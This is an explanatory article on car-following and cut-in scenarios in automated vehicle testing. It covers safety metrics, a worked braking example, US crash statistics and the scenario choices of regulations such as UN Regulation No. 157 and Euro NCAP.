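# Car-following and cut-in scenarios in automated vehicle safety testing

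## The two scenarios and how they are measured

Car-following and cut-in scenarios are two standard situations in the safety testing of automated vehicles. In a car-following scenario, the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle) travels behind a stopped, slower or braking lead vehicle in the same lane. In a cut-in scenario, a vehicle from an adjacent lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. In both scenarios, the ego vehicle can hit the back of the other vehicle. The main difference is that the ego vehicle has usually had time to set its own following distance in car-following, whereas the other driver determines the initial gap in a cut-in.

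Test mileage alone cannot show that an automated vehicle is safe, because dangerous events are so rare in ordinary traffic that collecting enough of them would take billions of miles (Liu, Wang et al., 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Scenarios let testers stage those events in simulation or on a track.

### The systems under test

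An automated driving system performs the whole driving task for a sustained period, with no human watching the road. A driver assistance system may also steer and control speed, but a human driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with both steering and speed, classifies those systems as Level 2 and automated driving systems as Levels 3 to 5.

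When another car cuts in, a driver using an assistance system must be ready to brake if the software does not. A Level 3 system can hand control back to the driver, but a close cut-in allows only about two seconds, which is hardly enough time, so the system has to handle the cut-in alone.

An automated vehicle has to drive safely only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive itself. For example, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Testers of such a system can leave out junctions and oncoming cars, but not slow traffic or lane changes.

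### Car-following

The three forms of the car-following scenario place different demands on the ego vehicle. In *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios* (2021), written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Rao, Deosthale and colleagues illustrate these forms with the agency's track tests for automatic emergency braking. All the tests take place on a straight road with no other traffic.

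- Lead vehicle stopped: the ego vehicle approaches at 25 mph (40 km/h) and has to lose all of that speed.
- Lead vehicle slower: the ego vehicle comes up at 25 mph behind a vehicle doing 10 mph, or at 45 mph behind one doing 20 mph. It has to lose only the difference.
- Lead vehicle braking: both vehicles travel at 35 mph (56 km/h), 13.8 m apart, until the lead vehicle brakes at 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s².

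When the lead vehicle is stopped or slower, the two vehicles are on a collision course from the start, and much depends on how early the ego vehicle detects the one ahead. In the braking scenario, they are not on a collision course at first, and the outcome depends heavily on the gap the ego vehicle was keeping before the lead vehicle braked. For automated driving systems, Rao and colleagues therefore let the vehicle under test set that gap itself. They reason that an automated system is responsible for the complete driving task, and that a test dictating its actions measures only how well it follows commands.

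The name "car-following" can mislead, because researchers who model traffic flow use it for ordinary, mostly uneventful driving in which a vehicle adjusts its speed to the one in front. In a paper for the user conference of the traffic simulator SUMO, Alms and colleagues (2024) object to using the label for a scenario in which the lead vehicle suddenly brakes, and prefer "braking" or "deceleration of the leading vehicle". Those terms describe the third form more clearly, but they do not cover a lead vehicle that is stopped or merely slow.

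### Cut-in and cut-out

A cut-in takes a few seconds, and UN Regulation No. 157 defines exactly where its phases begin and end. The first phase is drift, while all four wheels of the other vehicle are still in the adjacent lane. Drivers never hold the exact centre of a lane, and the regulation treats up to 0.375 m of sideways wander as normal. Once the vehicle's centre is further out than that, an attentive driver could begin to perceive a cut-in. The lane change itself starts when the outer edge of the front tyre nearest the lane marking crosses the marking. The regulation measures how close the cut-in is at a line 0.3 m past the marking. The lane change ends when the rear wheels have fully crossed.

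These small sideways distances can correspond to a change of several metres in the gap between the vehicles. Take a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide, moving sideways at 1 m/s. From the end of normal wander, it needs about half a second to reach the marking and another 0.3 s to reach the line beyond it. If the ego vehicle is closing in at 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 6.5 m in that time. A gap quoted for a cut-in is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the phase at which it applies.

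Most cut-ins are harmless. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found 2,992 cut-ins in drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They kept only the 362, about one in eight, in which the vehicle cutting in was at least 5% slower than the ego vehicle and less than two seconds ahead of it.

A cut-out is a separate scenario from a cut-in. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle must then respond as it would when following a slow or stopped vehicle, but it sees that vehicle late and is often travelling at a speed suited to the one that just left. In the same motorway recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp counted 3,069 cut-outs, of which 819 revealed a vehicle slower than the ego vehicle.

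### From a logical scenario to a test case

The description "a car cuts in on a motorway" is too general to run as a test. A logical scenario makes it more specific by listing the quantities that may vary and giving each a range or a probability distribution. For example, the ego vehicle's speed might range from 60 to 130 km/h and the gap from 5 to 60 m. Fixing every quantity at one value produces a concrete scenario, a single test case that another laboratory can repeat.

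A vehicle might meet a virtually infinite number of situations, and, as de Gelder and Op den Camp explain, a list of scenarios that recorded every movement of every vehicle over time would be unmanageably long. By using ranges of a few parameters instead, testers can generate cases that no one has filmed and estimate how likely each one is. Liu and colleagues reduce a cut-in to just two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when the other vehicle starts to move sideways, and assume that this vehicle then holds its speed whatever the ego vehicle does.

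### Time headway, time to collision and required deceleration

Three measures assess danger using the gap between two vehicles and their speeds. Let *g* be the gap in metres from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the vehicle ahead, *v* the speed of the ego vehicle and *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second. The closing speed is *v* − *u*.

- Time headway = *g* / *v*
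- Time to collision = *g* / (*v* − *u*), if *v* is greater than *u*
- Required deceleration = (*v* − *u*)² / (2*g*), if *v* is greater than *u*

Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now. It is easy to measure and explain. According to the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), regulators in several countries use it in recommendations to drivers and as a threshold for fines. But it leaves out the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h with a gap of 20 m, the headway is 0.65 s whether the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 110 km/h or is stationary.

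Definitions of headway also vary. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) measures it from front to front, which adds the length of the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is 4.5 m long, a headway of 0.65 s becomes 0.80 s, even though the gap between the vehicles is the same.

Time to collision uses both vehicles' speeds. It is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course. When the gap is not closing, there is no impact to predict, so analysts set the value to infinity, as in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026). At equal speeds, the time to collision is therefore infinite whether the gap is 50 m or 2 m.

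Vehicles often follow one another at the same speed, and NHTSA's test with a braking lead vehicle begins in this state. With both vehicles at 35 mph and 13.8 m apart, the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Only the headway, at 0.88 s, indicates any danger. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a new measure for this situation, on the grounds that the usual measures are undefined or trivial until the follower is faster than the leader.

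Time to collision also doesn't account for how much speed the ego vehicle has to lose. Required deceleration, which many papers call DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), does. It is the constant braking rate that would just avoid contact. If the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate *a*, the closing speed falls to zero in (*v* − *u*)/*a* seconds. The average closing speed over that time is half its starting value, so the gap shrinks by (*v* − *u*)²/(2*a*) metres. Setting this distance equal to *g* gives *a* = (*v* − *u*)²/(2*g*).

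Required deceleration also equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so two cases with the same time to collision can differ widely in difficulty. At 2.4 s, a closing speed of 30 km/h requires gentle braking at 1.7 m/s², while a closing speed of 90 km/h requires 5.2 m/s². Liu and colleagues accordingly grade their cut-in tests by required deceleration, from trivial to infeasible.

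Required deceleration, like time to collision, is calculated on the assumption that the other vehicle carries on as before. According to *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised junctions, this assumption suits car-following better than turning, crossing or evasive manoeuvres. If the vehicle ahead is braking, its deceleration must be added, at least if it is still moving when the speeds match. The basic formula also leaves out the time before braking begins, the time the brakes take to build up force, and road grip.

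All three measures are harder to apply to cut-ins because they assume that the other vehicle is already ahead in the same lane. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, some vehicles cutting in hit the ego vehicle from the side. These crashes had no time-to-collision value because the other vehicle was never in front.

### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 110 km/h (30.56 m/s) on a motorway and another car cuts in ahead of it at a steady 80 km/h (22.22 m/s). The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The table gives the three measures for gaps of 20 m and 10 m when the ego vehicle recognises the cut-in. The last column allows for a delay of 0.75 s before braking starts, a figure from one of the model drivers in UN Regulation No. 157. The gap shrinks by 8.33 × 0.75 = 6.25 m during the delay, and the formula for required deceleration is applied to the remaining gap.

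| Gap | Time headway | Time to collision | Required deceleration, braking at once | Required deceleration, braking after 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.65 s | 2.4 s | 1.7 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0.33 s | 1.2 s | 3.5 m/s² | 9.3 m/s² |

Halving the gap halves the headway and the time to collision, and doubles the deceleration needed if braking starts at once. With the delay, the shorter gap requires nearly four times as much deceleration as the longer one. The delay uses up 6.25 m of the gap in both cases, which is less than a third of the longer gap but well over half of the shorter one. Under UN Regulation No. 157, there is an "imminent collision risk" when only braking at 5 m/s² or more can prevent a crash. In the 20 m cut-in, the deceleration needed stays well below that level throughout the delay, but in the 10 m cut-in it passes that level after less than 0.4 s.

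A deceleration of 9.3 m/s² is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road, where a friction coefficient of 1.0 allows 9.8 m/s². In practice the ego vehicle would probably crash. The same model driver initially brakes at no more than about 7.6 m/s² and takes 0.6 s to reach that level. After the delay, only 3.75 m of the 10 m gap remains, which would close in 0.45 s at 8.33 m/s. The ego vehicle therefore hits the other car before the brakes reach full force, while still travelling about 25 km/h faster than it. From a gap of 20 m, the same driver matches the other car's speed with almost 7 m to spare.

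All this assumes good grip. Rao and colleagues suggest friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1 as a starting range for tests. At 0.1, roughly the grip of ice, no car can brake at much more than 1 m/s², and the cut-in at 20 m also ends in a collision, even if braking starts immediately.

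## What crash data say about rear-end and lane-change collisions

In US data on human drivers, car-following and cut-ins account for a much larger share of minor crashes than of deaths. This weakens a common argument for testing them, that they dominate serious crashes. Their share also depends on whether analysts classify crashes by how the vehicles hit each other or by what the drivers were doing just before.

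### Collision types by severity

US police reported about 6.1 million crashes in 2023. Of these, 1.7 million caused injuries but no deaths, and 37,654 were fatal. The table below uses figures from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, which sorts crashes by the first event that caused harm. If that event was a collision between vehicles in traffic, the report also records how the vehicles hit each other. In an angle collision, the front of one vehicle typically strikes the side of another, often at a junction.

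| First harmful event | All crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 28.5% | 27.2% | 7.2% | 1.5 |
| Sideswipe | 14.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| Angle collision | 22.7% | 29.4% | 18.7% | 5.1 |
| Head-on collision | 2.8% | 5.1% | 11.2% | 24.2 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.1% | 3.6% | 18.0% | 98.2 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 14.2% | 15.1% | 27.5% | 11.9 |
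| All crashes, including other types | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |

Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash overall, the second most common among injury crashes, after angle collisions, and the fifth most common among fatal crashes. 26% of rear-end collisions injure someone without killing anyone, compared with 28% of all crashes, but a rear-end collision is only a quarter as likely as the average crash to be fatal.

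The fatal column is a complete count, so sampling error cannot explain the small share of rear-end collisions among fatal crashes. The other columns are estimates from a sample of police reports, according to NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025). The total is less certain than the fatal count because police never hear about many minor crashes.

### Why rear-end collisions are less deadly

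Rear-end collisions are usually less severe than head-on collisions, mainly because the closing speed is lower. When two cars of equal mass collide and stay together, each car's speed changes by half the closing speed. If both are travelling at 80 km/h and meet head-on, the closing speed is 160 km/h and each car's speed changes by 80 km/h. If a car travelling at 80 km/h hits the back of one travelling at 50 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h and each car's speed changes by 15 km/h. The energy available to crush the cars grows with the square of the closing speed, so it is about 28 times as great in the head-on crash.

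Rear-end collisions lose much of this advantage when the vehicle ahead is stopped on a fast road. When a car hits a stopped car at 110 km/h, each car's speed changes by 55 km/h, the same as in a head-on crash between two cars travelling at 55 km/h each.

The direction of the impact also affects how badly people are hurt. In a rear-end collision, the front of one car and the boot of the other crumple before the damage reaches the people inside. A car's side has much less structure to absorb an impact, and a pedestrian has none. When two vehicles travelling the same way sideswipe each other, they often lose little speed, and the greater danger is a second collision with something else.

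NHTSA's figures by speed limit suggest that the risk of a crash being fatal depends on both the vehicles' speed and their directions of travel. On roads with a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less, 2.0 of every 1,000 vehicles in multi-vehicle crashes were in a fatal crash. The figure was 13.2 on roads with a 55 mph (89 km/h) limit, but 9.3 on roads with limits of 60 mph (97 km/h) or more. A likely explanation is that many 55 mph roads are rural roads with junctions and no barrier against oncoming traffic, while many of the faster roads are motorways.

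### Why the collision type does not identify a cut-in

A rear-end collision is a fairly good sign that one vehicle was following another, but no collision type indicates a cut-in as reliably, because the type describes only how the vehicles made contact.

When a car moves into the lane just ahead of another, a resulting crash can be classified in several ways. If the driver behind brakes too late and hits the car from behind, the crash counts as a rear-end collision. If the cars touch while the first is still crossing the lane marking, it counts as a sideswipe, or perhaps as an angle collision if the first car is turned sharply enough. If the driver behind swerves and hits the barrier, it counts as a fixed-object collision, because the barrier caused the first harm. If that driver brakes in time but a third vehicle runs into the back of their car, it counts as a rear-end collision between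 two vehicles that never changed lanes.

Sideswipes do not always involve a lane change either. The 2023 table combines sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction with those between vehicles travelling in opposite directions. In *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, a study for NHTSA, Wang (2019) counted the two kinds separately for 2011–2015. Sideswipes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions caused about three times as many deaths as sideswipes during lane changes, in a sixth as many crashes. Many of the 967 fatal sideswipes in 2023 may therefore not have involved a cut-in.

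### Sorting crashes by what happened beforehand

A pre-crash typology sorts crashes by how the vehicles were moving and what event made the crash imminent, which comes closer to the scenarios that testers use. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) defines 37 scenarios by combining a General Motors list with an earlier government one. It applies them to about 5.9 million crashes in 2004 that involved at least one light vehicle (a car, SUV, van or pickup).

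Three of the 37 scenarios correspond to the three forms of car-following, and another covers lane changes between vehicles traveling in the same direction. The table gives their shares of crashes, direct economic cost and functional years lost. Functional years lost are the years of life lost to death plus the years of normal functioning that survivors lose to injury.

| Pre-crash scenario, 2004 | Crashes | Economic cost | Functional years lost |
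|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Lead vehicle braking | 7.2% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Lead vehicle slower | 3.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Vehicle changing lanes | 5.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| These four together | 32.8% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Loss of control without a prior manoeuvre or speed change | 8.9% | 13.2% | 17.3% |

The four scenarios together account for a third of crashes but less than a fifth of the functional years lost. Loss of control, typically by a driver going straight on a wet or slippery road, accounts for almost as many lost years on its own.

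The split between a stopped and a braking lead vehicle is less clear than the table suggests. In about half of the two-vehicle crashes with a stopped lead vehicle, that vehicle had slowed to a stop before the one behind hit it. Moving those crashes to the braking group would roughly double its size. A test that begins with a stationary vehicle far ahead reproduces only some of the crashes in the stopped-vehicle group, which is the largest.

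Sorting crashes by scenario also identifies relevant crashes that sorting by collision type would miss. About 14,000 crashes in the three lead-vehicle scenarios and 29,000 in the lane-change scenario involved only one vehicle. Presumably many of these drivers avoided the other vehicle and then hit something else or left the road. The lead-vehicle scenarios also accounted for 68% of the roughly 400,000 crashes that involved more than two vehicles.

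### Counting deaths by scenario

The 2007 typology was a poor basis for counting deaths because it relied on a sample of police reports that, as Wang notes, consistently underestimated fatalities. The national census of fatal crashes was more accurate, but until 2010 it lacked the variables needed to identify pre-crash scenarios, according to *Heavy Truck Pre-Crash Scenarios for Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Toma, Swanson and colleagues, 2014).

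Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019) combined the two databases in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*. They defined 36 scenarios in nine groups, including rear-end, lane change, opposite direction, crossing paths and road departure. Together, the groups cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes involving light vehicles.

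Wang used the same years and a similar approach, but divided crashes more finely, into 84 scenarios, and estimated the deaths, injuries and cost for each. Wang counted only crashes in which a passenger vehicle made the critical movement, which excludes a truck running into a queue of cars. About 5.4 million crashes a year met this condition, and they killed 26,558 people a year. The percentages below are shares of that group.

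| Pre-crash scenario, 2011–2015 | Crashes | Serious injuries | Deaths | Cost to society | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 20.2% | 14.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.4 |
| Lead vehicle braking | 6.9% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 0.4 |
| Lead vehicle slower | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Lane change or merge | 9.2% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| These four together | 39.5% | 27.1% | 6.4% | 24.1% | 0.8 |
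| Single vehicle leaving the road | 17.7% | 20.6% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 10.1 |

The four scenarios cost society about as much as crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road. Those crashes are costly mainly because they kill so many people, and Wang values a death at $9.9 million, compared with about $49,000 for a minor injury (in 2017 dollars). Rear-end crashes are costly because there are so many of them. They injure nearly 900,000 people a year, about 91% of whom have only minor injuries.

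The "serious injuries" column covers nonfatal injuries ranked from serious to critical on a medical scale. It is less reliable than the count of deaths because police record injuries in broad categories at the roadside, and Wang converted these to the medical scale using fixed proportions from older crash samples. The proportions are the same for every kind of crash, so the method may overstate serious injuries in rear-end crashes if injuries in a given police category tend to be milder in those crashes.

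Crashes with a slower lead vehicle make up only about a tenth of the crashes in the three lead-vehicle groups but account for almost half of the deaths. Per crash, this scenario is about seven times as deadly as the other two. Speed is a plausible reason. In Toma and colleagues' data on heavy trucks, crashes with a slower lead vehicle often happened where the limit was 55 mph or more, while crashes with a stopped lead vehicle often happened at traffic lights. Crashes with a slower lead vehicle also happened in the dark more often than those in any other scenario. Weighting tests by the number of crashes alone would give this scenario the least attention of the three, despite its higher death rate.

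These data also predate the spread of automatic emergency braking, which should prevent some rear-end crashes. According to Wang, manufacturers reported that 42% of 2018 models offered it as standard or optional equipment, up from 1.6% of 2013 models. Rear-end collisions still made up 28.5% of crashes in 2023, when many older cars without the technology were on the road.

### What is known about cut-ins

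None of these studies gives a figure for cut-ins alone. The closest is Wang's category of lane changes and merges, which accounts for about 503,000 crashes and 542 deaths a year. Nearly three-quarters of those crashes were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. In many of them, the driver changing lanes probably moved into a vehicle alongside, so the other driver had no gap in which to brake.

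In about 49,000 of the lane-change crashes, or one in ten, one vehicle hit the back of another. These crashes caused 128 deaths, almost a quarter of the lane-change total, and were about three times as deadly per crash as the sideswipes. They most resemble the cut-in that testers usually stage, in which the other vehicle ends up ahead of the test vehicle. But they also include crashes in which a driver changes lanes and hits a slower vehicle already there.

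The whole lane-change group, with 9.2% of crashes and 2.0% of deaths, can therefore serve as a rough upper limit for cut-ins. It excludes trucks that cut in, because Wang counted only movements by passenger vehicles. It also excludes some vehicles that drift out of their lane unintentionally, which Najm and colleagues treat as a separate scenario with 1.6% of crashes. A drifting vehicle can at first look much like a deliberate cut-in to a driver in the next lane.

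These figures are also hard to use for judging the importance of cut-in tests, because they concern what the driver changing lanes could have done differently, while a cut-in test concerns the vehicle behind. Wang compiled the lane-change group to estimate how many crashes blind-spot warnings might prevent. The crash counts do not include the gap and both vehicles' speeds when the lane change began, which analysts would need to determine how many of the 503,000 crashes the vehicle behind could have avoided.

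### Heavy trucks

A heavy truck makes a rear-end collision more dangerous for the people in the other vehicle. If a 36-tonne truck runs into the back of a 1.5-tonne car at a closing speed of 50 km/h and the two stay together, the car's speed jumps by 48 km/h, compared with 25 km/h if another 1.5-tonne car had hit it. In NHTSA's 2023 data, large trucks were involved in 21% of fatal two-vehicle crashes but only 12% of two-vehicle crashes that caused only property damage.

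Toma and colleagues examined 17 scenarios in which a heavy truck and another vehicle come into conflict, using data from 2004 to 2008. These scenarios led to about 233,000 crashes a year. Five rear-end scenarios together accounted for about 24% of the cost, more than any other group. Two scenarios with vehicles travelling in opposite directions accounted for 22%, and crossings at junctions for 17%.

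Rear-end crashes are the costliest group for trucks, but they account for only a quarter of the total cost of the 17 scenarios. Their share of all harm from truck crashes must be smaller, because the 17 scenarios leave out pedestrians, loss of control and vehicles running off the road. In a longer list of 22 individual scenarios, which includes loss of control, the costliest was a conflict with an oncoming vehicle when neither driver was attempting a manoeuvre. A stopped lead vehicle ranked fourth, a slower lead vehicle fifth, lane changes sixth and a braking lead vehicle seventh.

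Toma and colleagues also drew on detailed investigations of truck crashes between 2001 and 2003 that had killed or visibly injured someone. They found that 33% of the truck drivers had been following too closely and 35% had not kept an adequate lookout, both of which are directly relevant to car-following.

### Do the two situations dominate serious crashes?

The claim is roughly right for police-reported crashes of all severities, although the two situations account for less than half of them. Rear-end collisions and sideswipes made up 43.3% of US crashes in 2023. Wang used a different method and different years and found a similar figure, 39.5%, for the corresponding scenarios. Crashes with a lead vehicle are the most common broad group, ahead of those in which vehicles cross paths at junctions.

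Rear-end and lane-change collisions make up a large share of injury crashes, but not a majority. Rear-end collisions and sideswipes accounted for 34.7% of injury crashes in 2023, while angle collisions alone accounted for 29.4%. Wang's estimates put the share at about 27% when counting only injuries ranked serious or worse on the medical scale.

Rear-end collisions and sideswipes together made up 9.7% of fatal crashes in 2023, about half the share of pedestrian collisions and about a third of the share of collisions with fixed objects. The sideswipes include some between oncoming vehicles, so the share from car-following and lane changes could be lower. But some of the fatal collisions with fixed objects may have begun when a driver swerved to avoid a vehicle ahead, which would make the share higher.

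The claim is most plausible for motorways, where there is so little crossing or oncoming traffic that most conflicts involve the vehicle ahead or one in the next lane. NHTSA's table of collision types covers all roads together, but removing all angle, head-on, pedestrian, cyclist and train collisions from the 2023 totals gives a rough idea of how much the type of road might matter. Rear-end collisions and sideswipes make up 59% of the remaining injury crashes but only 20% of the remaining fatal crashes. Collisions with fixed objects and rollovers account for another 70% of those fatal crashes.

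The 20% is probably too low for a real motorway, where trees, ditches and sharp bends close to the road are less common. Data by speed limit provide another check. On US roads with limits of 60 mph or more, 3,819 fatal crashes in 2023 involved a single vehicle. Another 9,409 vehicles were in fatal multi-vehicle crashes, which is about 4,200 crashes at the national average of 2.24 vehicles each. Even if all of these had begun with car-following or a lane change, the two situations would account for only slightly more than half of the fatal crashes on these roads.

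Some of those fast roads are ordinary rural highways, so the proportion on motorways alone could be higher or lower. It could also differ in other countries, where speed limits, barriers and the share of truck traffic are different. The two situations probably account for most motorway injury crashes and most fatal motorway crashes between vehicles, but the US figures give no good reason to believe that they account for most fatal motorway crashes overall.

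## Why regulators and researchers chose these scenarios

Regulators and researchers chose car-following and cut-in scenarios partly for safety and partly for convenience. Drivers meet these situations constantly, and they are the main hazards for a system that keeps its lane on a motorway. Testers can also describe them with few parameters, have plenty of data on them, and can easily stage and score them. Crash data alone do not explain the choice, because these situations account for a much larger share of crashes than of deaths.

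### Reasons that concern safety

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, includes rear-end tests because these crashes make up over a quarter of the total, although the injuries are usually minor. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues from the robotaxi company Waymo, quotes this explanation. For its pedestrian and cyclist tests, Euro NCAP cites severe injuries as well as frequency. The reasoning for the rear-end tests agrees with the US data and suits a rating meant to reduce the number of crashes, but it is a weaker reason for using the same tests to judge whether an automated vehicle is likely to kill someone.

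According to Schnelle and colleagues, consumer tests target crashes that are frequent, severe or both, but only if current technology could prevent them or reduce their severity and if current track equipment can reproduce them. A deadly type of crash can therefore be left out because nobody has a safe way to stage it.

Scenarios that are common in ordinary traffic are worth testing, regardless of how often they appear in crash data. Most cut-ins are harmless, but a fleet encounters so many that even a rare error matters. Suppose 10,000 automated vehicles each encounter 20 cut-ins a day. If their errors cause a crash in one of every million cut-ins, the fleet has a cut-in crash about every five days.

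The best safety argument for these scenarios applies to motorway systems that keep a vehicle in its lane. With no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, such a vehicle can come into conflict with traffic ahead in only three main ways. These are deceleration, cut-in and cut-out, the "traffic critical scenarios" in United Nations Regulation No. 157. For these systems, the choice of scenarios follows from the design of the road and the vehicle, whatever share of national road deaths the three situations cause.

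All three also have a clear expected response, which is to brake. Braking is almost always possible, and it reduces the harm even when it comes too late to prevent a collision. Having a clear expected response also makes a test easy to score, because the tester mainly has to check whether the vehicles touched. At a junction, the right action may depend on who has priority and whether the other driver is giving way, so two careful drivers might act differently.

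Even on a motorway, braking alone is not always enough, because a hard stop may prevent a collision in front but cause one behind. The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", and also provides for emergency manoeuvres that cross a lane marking. A test with no traffic behind the ego vehicle cannot show whether braking would cause a rear collision.

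### Reasons that concern convenience

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of possible test cases. If testers try ten values of each, two parameters give 100 cases and six give a million. Testers can describe a basic cut-in with only a gap and a difference in speed, but for a junction with several road users they need a position, speed and intention for each one.

These scenarios have few parameters partly because testers simplify what the other driver does. In car-following, for example, they may assume that the lead vehicle brakes at a constant rate. Without such an assumption, car-following takes many more parameters. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it by the starting conditions and the lead vehicle's speed at every time step. At ten steps a second, ten seconds of driving takes more than 100 numbers.

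Researchers also have plenty of data on both situations, because any long recording of motorway traffic contains thousands of examples. Anyone estimating a crash rate needs to know how often each combination of gaps and speeds occurs. Zhou and colleagues point out that such data are difficult to collect for every kind of driving behaviour, and that too small a data set makes the estimated crash rate unreliable.

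On a track, both scenarios need little more than a straight road and a soft dummy car on a moving platform. Because the vehicles travel in the same direction, a failed test usually ends in a much gentler impact than a failed head-on test would.

The available equipment affects what regulators require. UN Regulation No. 157 calls for cars in its following and cut-in tests, but it calls for motorcycles only if standardised motorcycle dummies exist that testers can use safely. Motorcyclists are far more exposed in a crash than people in cars, so safety alone would not justify leaving motorcycles out.

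Tests that are easy to run have some value for safety. If different laboratories can repeat a test, a regulator can compare vehicles and catch a new software version that performs worse than the old one. But these tests cannot replace harder ones that address deadlier crashes.

### Which scenarios each scheme includes

Some of the main schemes test systems that control speed continuously, while others test systems that intervene only in an emergency. The table compares UN Regulation No. 157, the international standard ISO 34502, two sets of Euro NCAP tests, and FMVSS 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking.

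| Scheme | Systems covered | Car-following | Cut-in and cut-out | Also covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Yes | Yes | Blocked lanes, pedestrians in the lane |
| ISO 34502 | Automated driving on motorways | Yes | Yes | The ego vehicle's own lane changes, sensor and control problems |
| Euro NCAP highway assistance tests (2020) | Driver assistance | Yes | Yes | Driver engagement |
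| Euro NCAP emergency braking tests (2021) | Emergency braking | Yes | No | Turning across oncoming traffic, pedestrians, cyclists |
| FMVSS 127 | Emergency braking | Yes | No | Pedestrians |

The original version of UN Regulation No. 157 limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. The three critical scenarios stayed the same but became much harder at higher speeds. Braking at a steady 5 m/s², a vehicle needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and 130 m from 130 km/h, so the system has to detect a stationary vehicle from much further away. The regulation's example charts of avoidable collisions still only go up to 60 km/h.

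The amendment also weakened the original argument for the three scenarios, because a system that can change lanes may itself cut in on another vehicle, which none of the three covers. The regulation addresses this with separate requirements, including a test that the system can detect vehicles beside and behind it.

The regulation's minimum list of track tests is longer than its list of critical scenarios. In the car-following test, the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more, about twice the rate in NHTSA's test with a braking lead vehicle. Cut-in tests must vary the other vehicle's speed, acceleration and sideways movement, and include some cases where no system could avoid a collision. Other tests place a pedestrian dummy in the lane or move it across at 5 km/h. The system may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians, but people sometimes walk on motorways, for example after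 a breakdown.

In a safety evaluation framework first published in 2020, Japan's car manufacturers' association defined 24 traffic scenarios for motorways. It derived them by combining types of road section, whether the ego vehicle keeps or changes its lane, and whether another vehicle cuts in, cuts out, speeds up or slows down, rather than by starting with a list of common crashes. ISO 34502, published in 2022, uses much the same method and also covers hazards that affect the vehicle's sensors or control, such as glare or a strong side wind.

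The three scenarios in UN Regulation No. 157 correspond roughly to the part of this grid in which the ego vehicle keeps its lane and another vehicle creates a danger ahead. Anyone can check the grid for missing combinations, but it can still omit situations that its categories do not describe, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

Euro NCAP's cut-in test for highway assistance uses a dummy car that makes a full lane change of 3.5 m, according to Schnelle and colleagues. The protocol gives the time to collision at the end of the lane change, when the rear of the dummy is in the middle of the lane. UN Regulation No. 157 measures it much earlier, when the car is 0.3 m past the lane marking. From there, a car 1.8 m wide moving sideways at 1 m/s takes another 2.35 s to reach the middle of a 3.5 m lane. So if both vehicles hold their speeds, a Euro NCAP cut-in with a time to collision of 1.5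 s is the same manoeuvre as a UN cut-in with one of 3.85 s.

Euro NCAP reorganised its whole rating in 2026. Tests of speed and steering assistance now fall under "Safe Driving", and emergency braking tests fall under "Crash Avoidance", which includes rear-end scenarios as well as those involving junctions, oncoming vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

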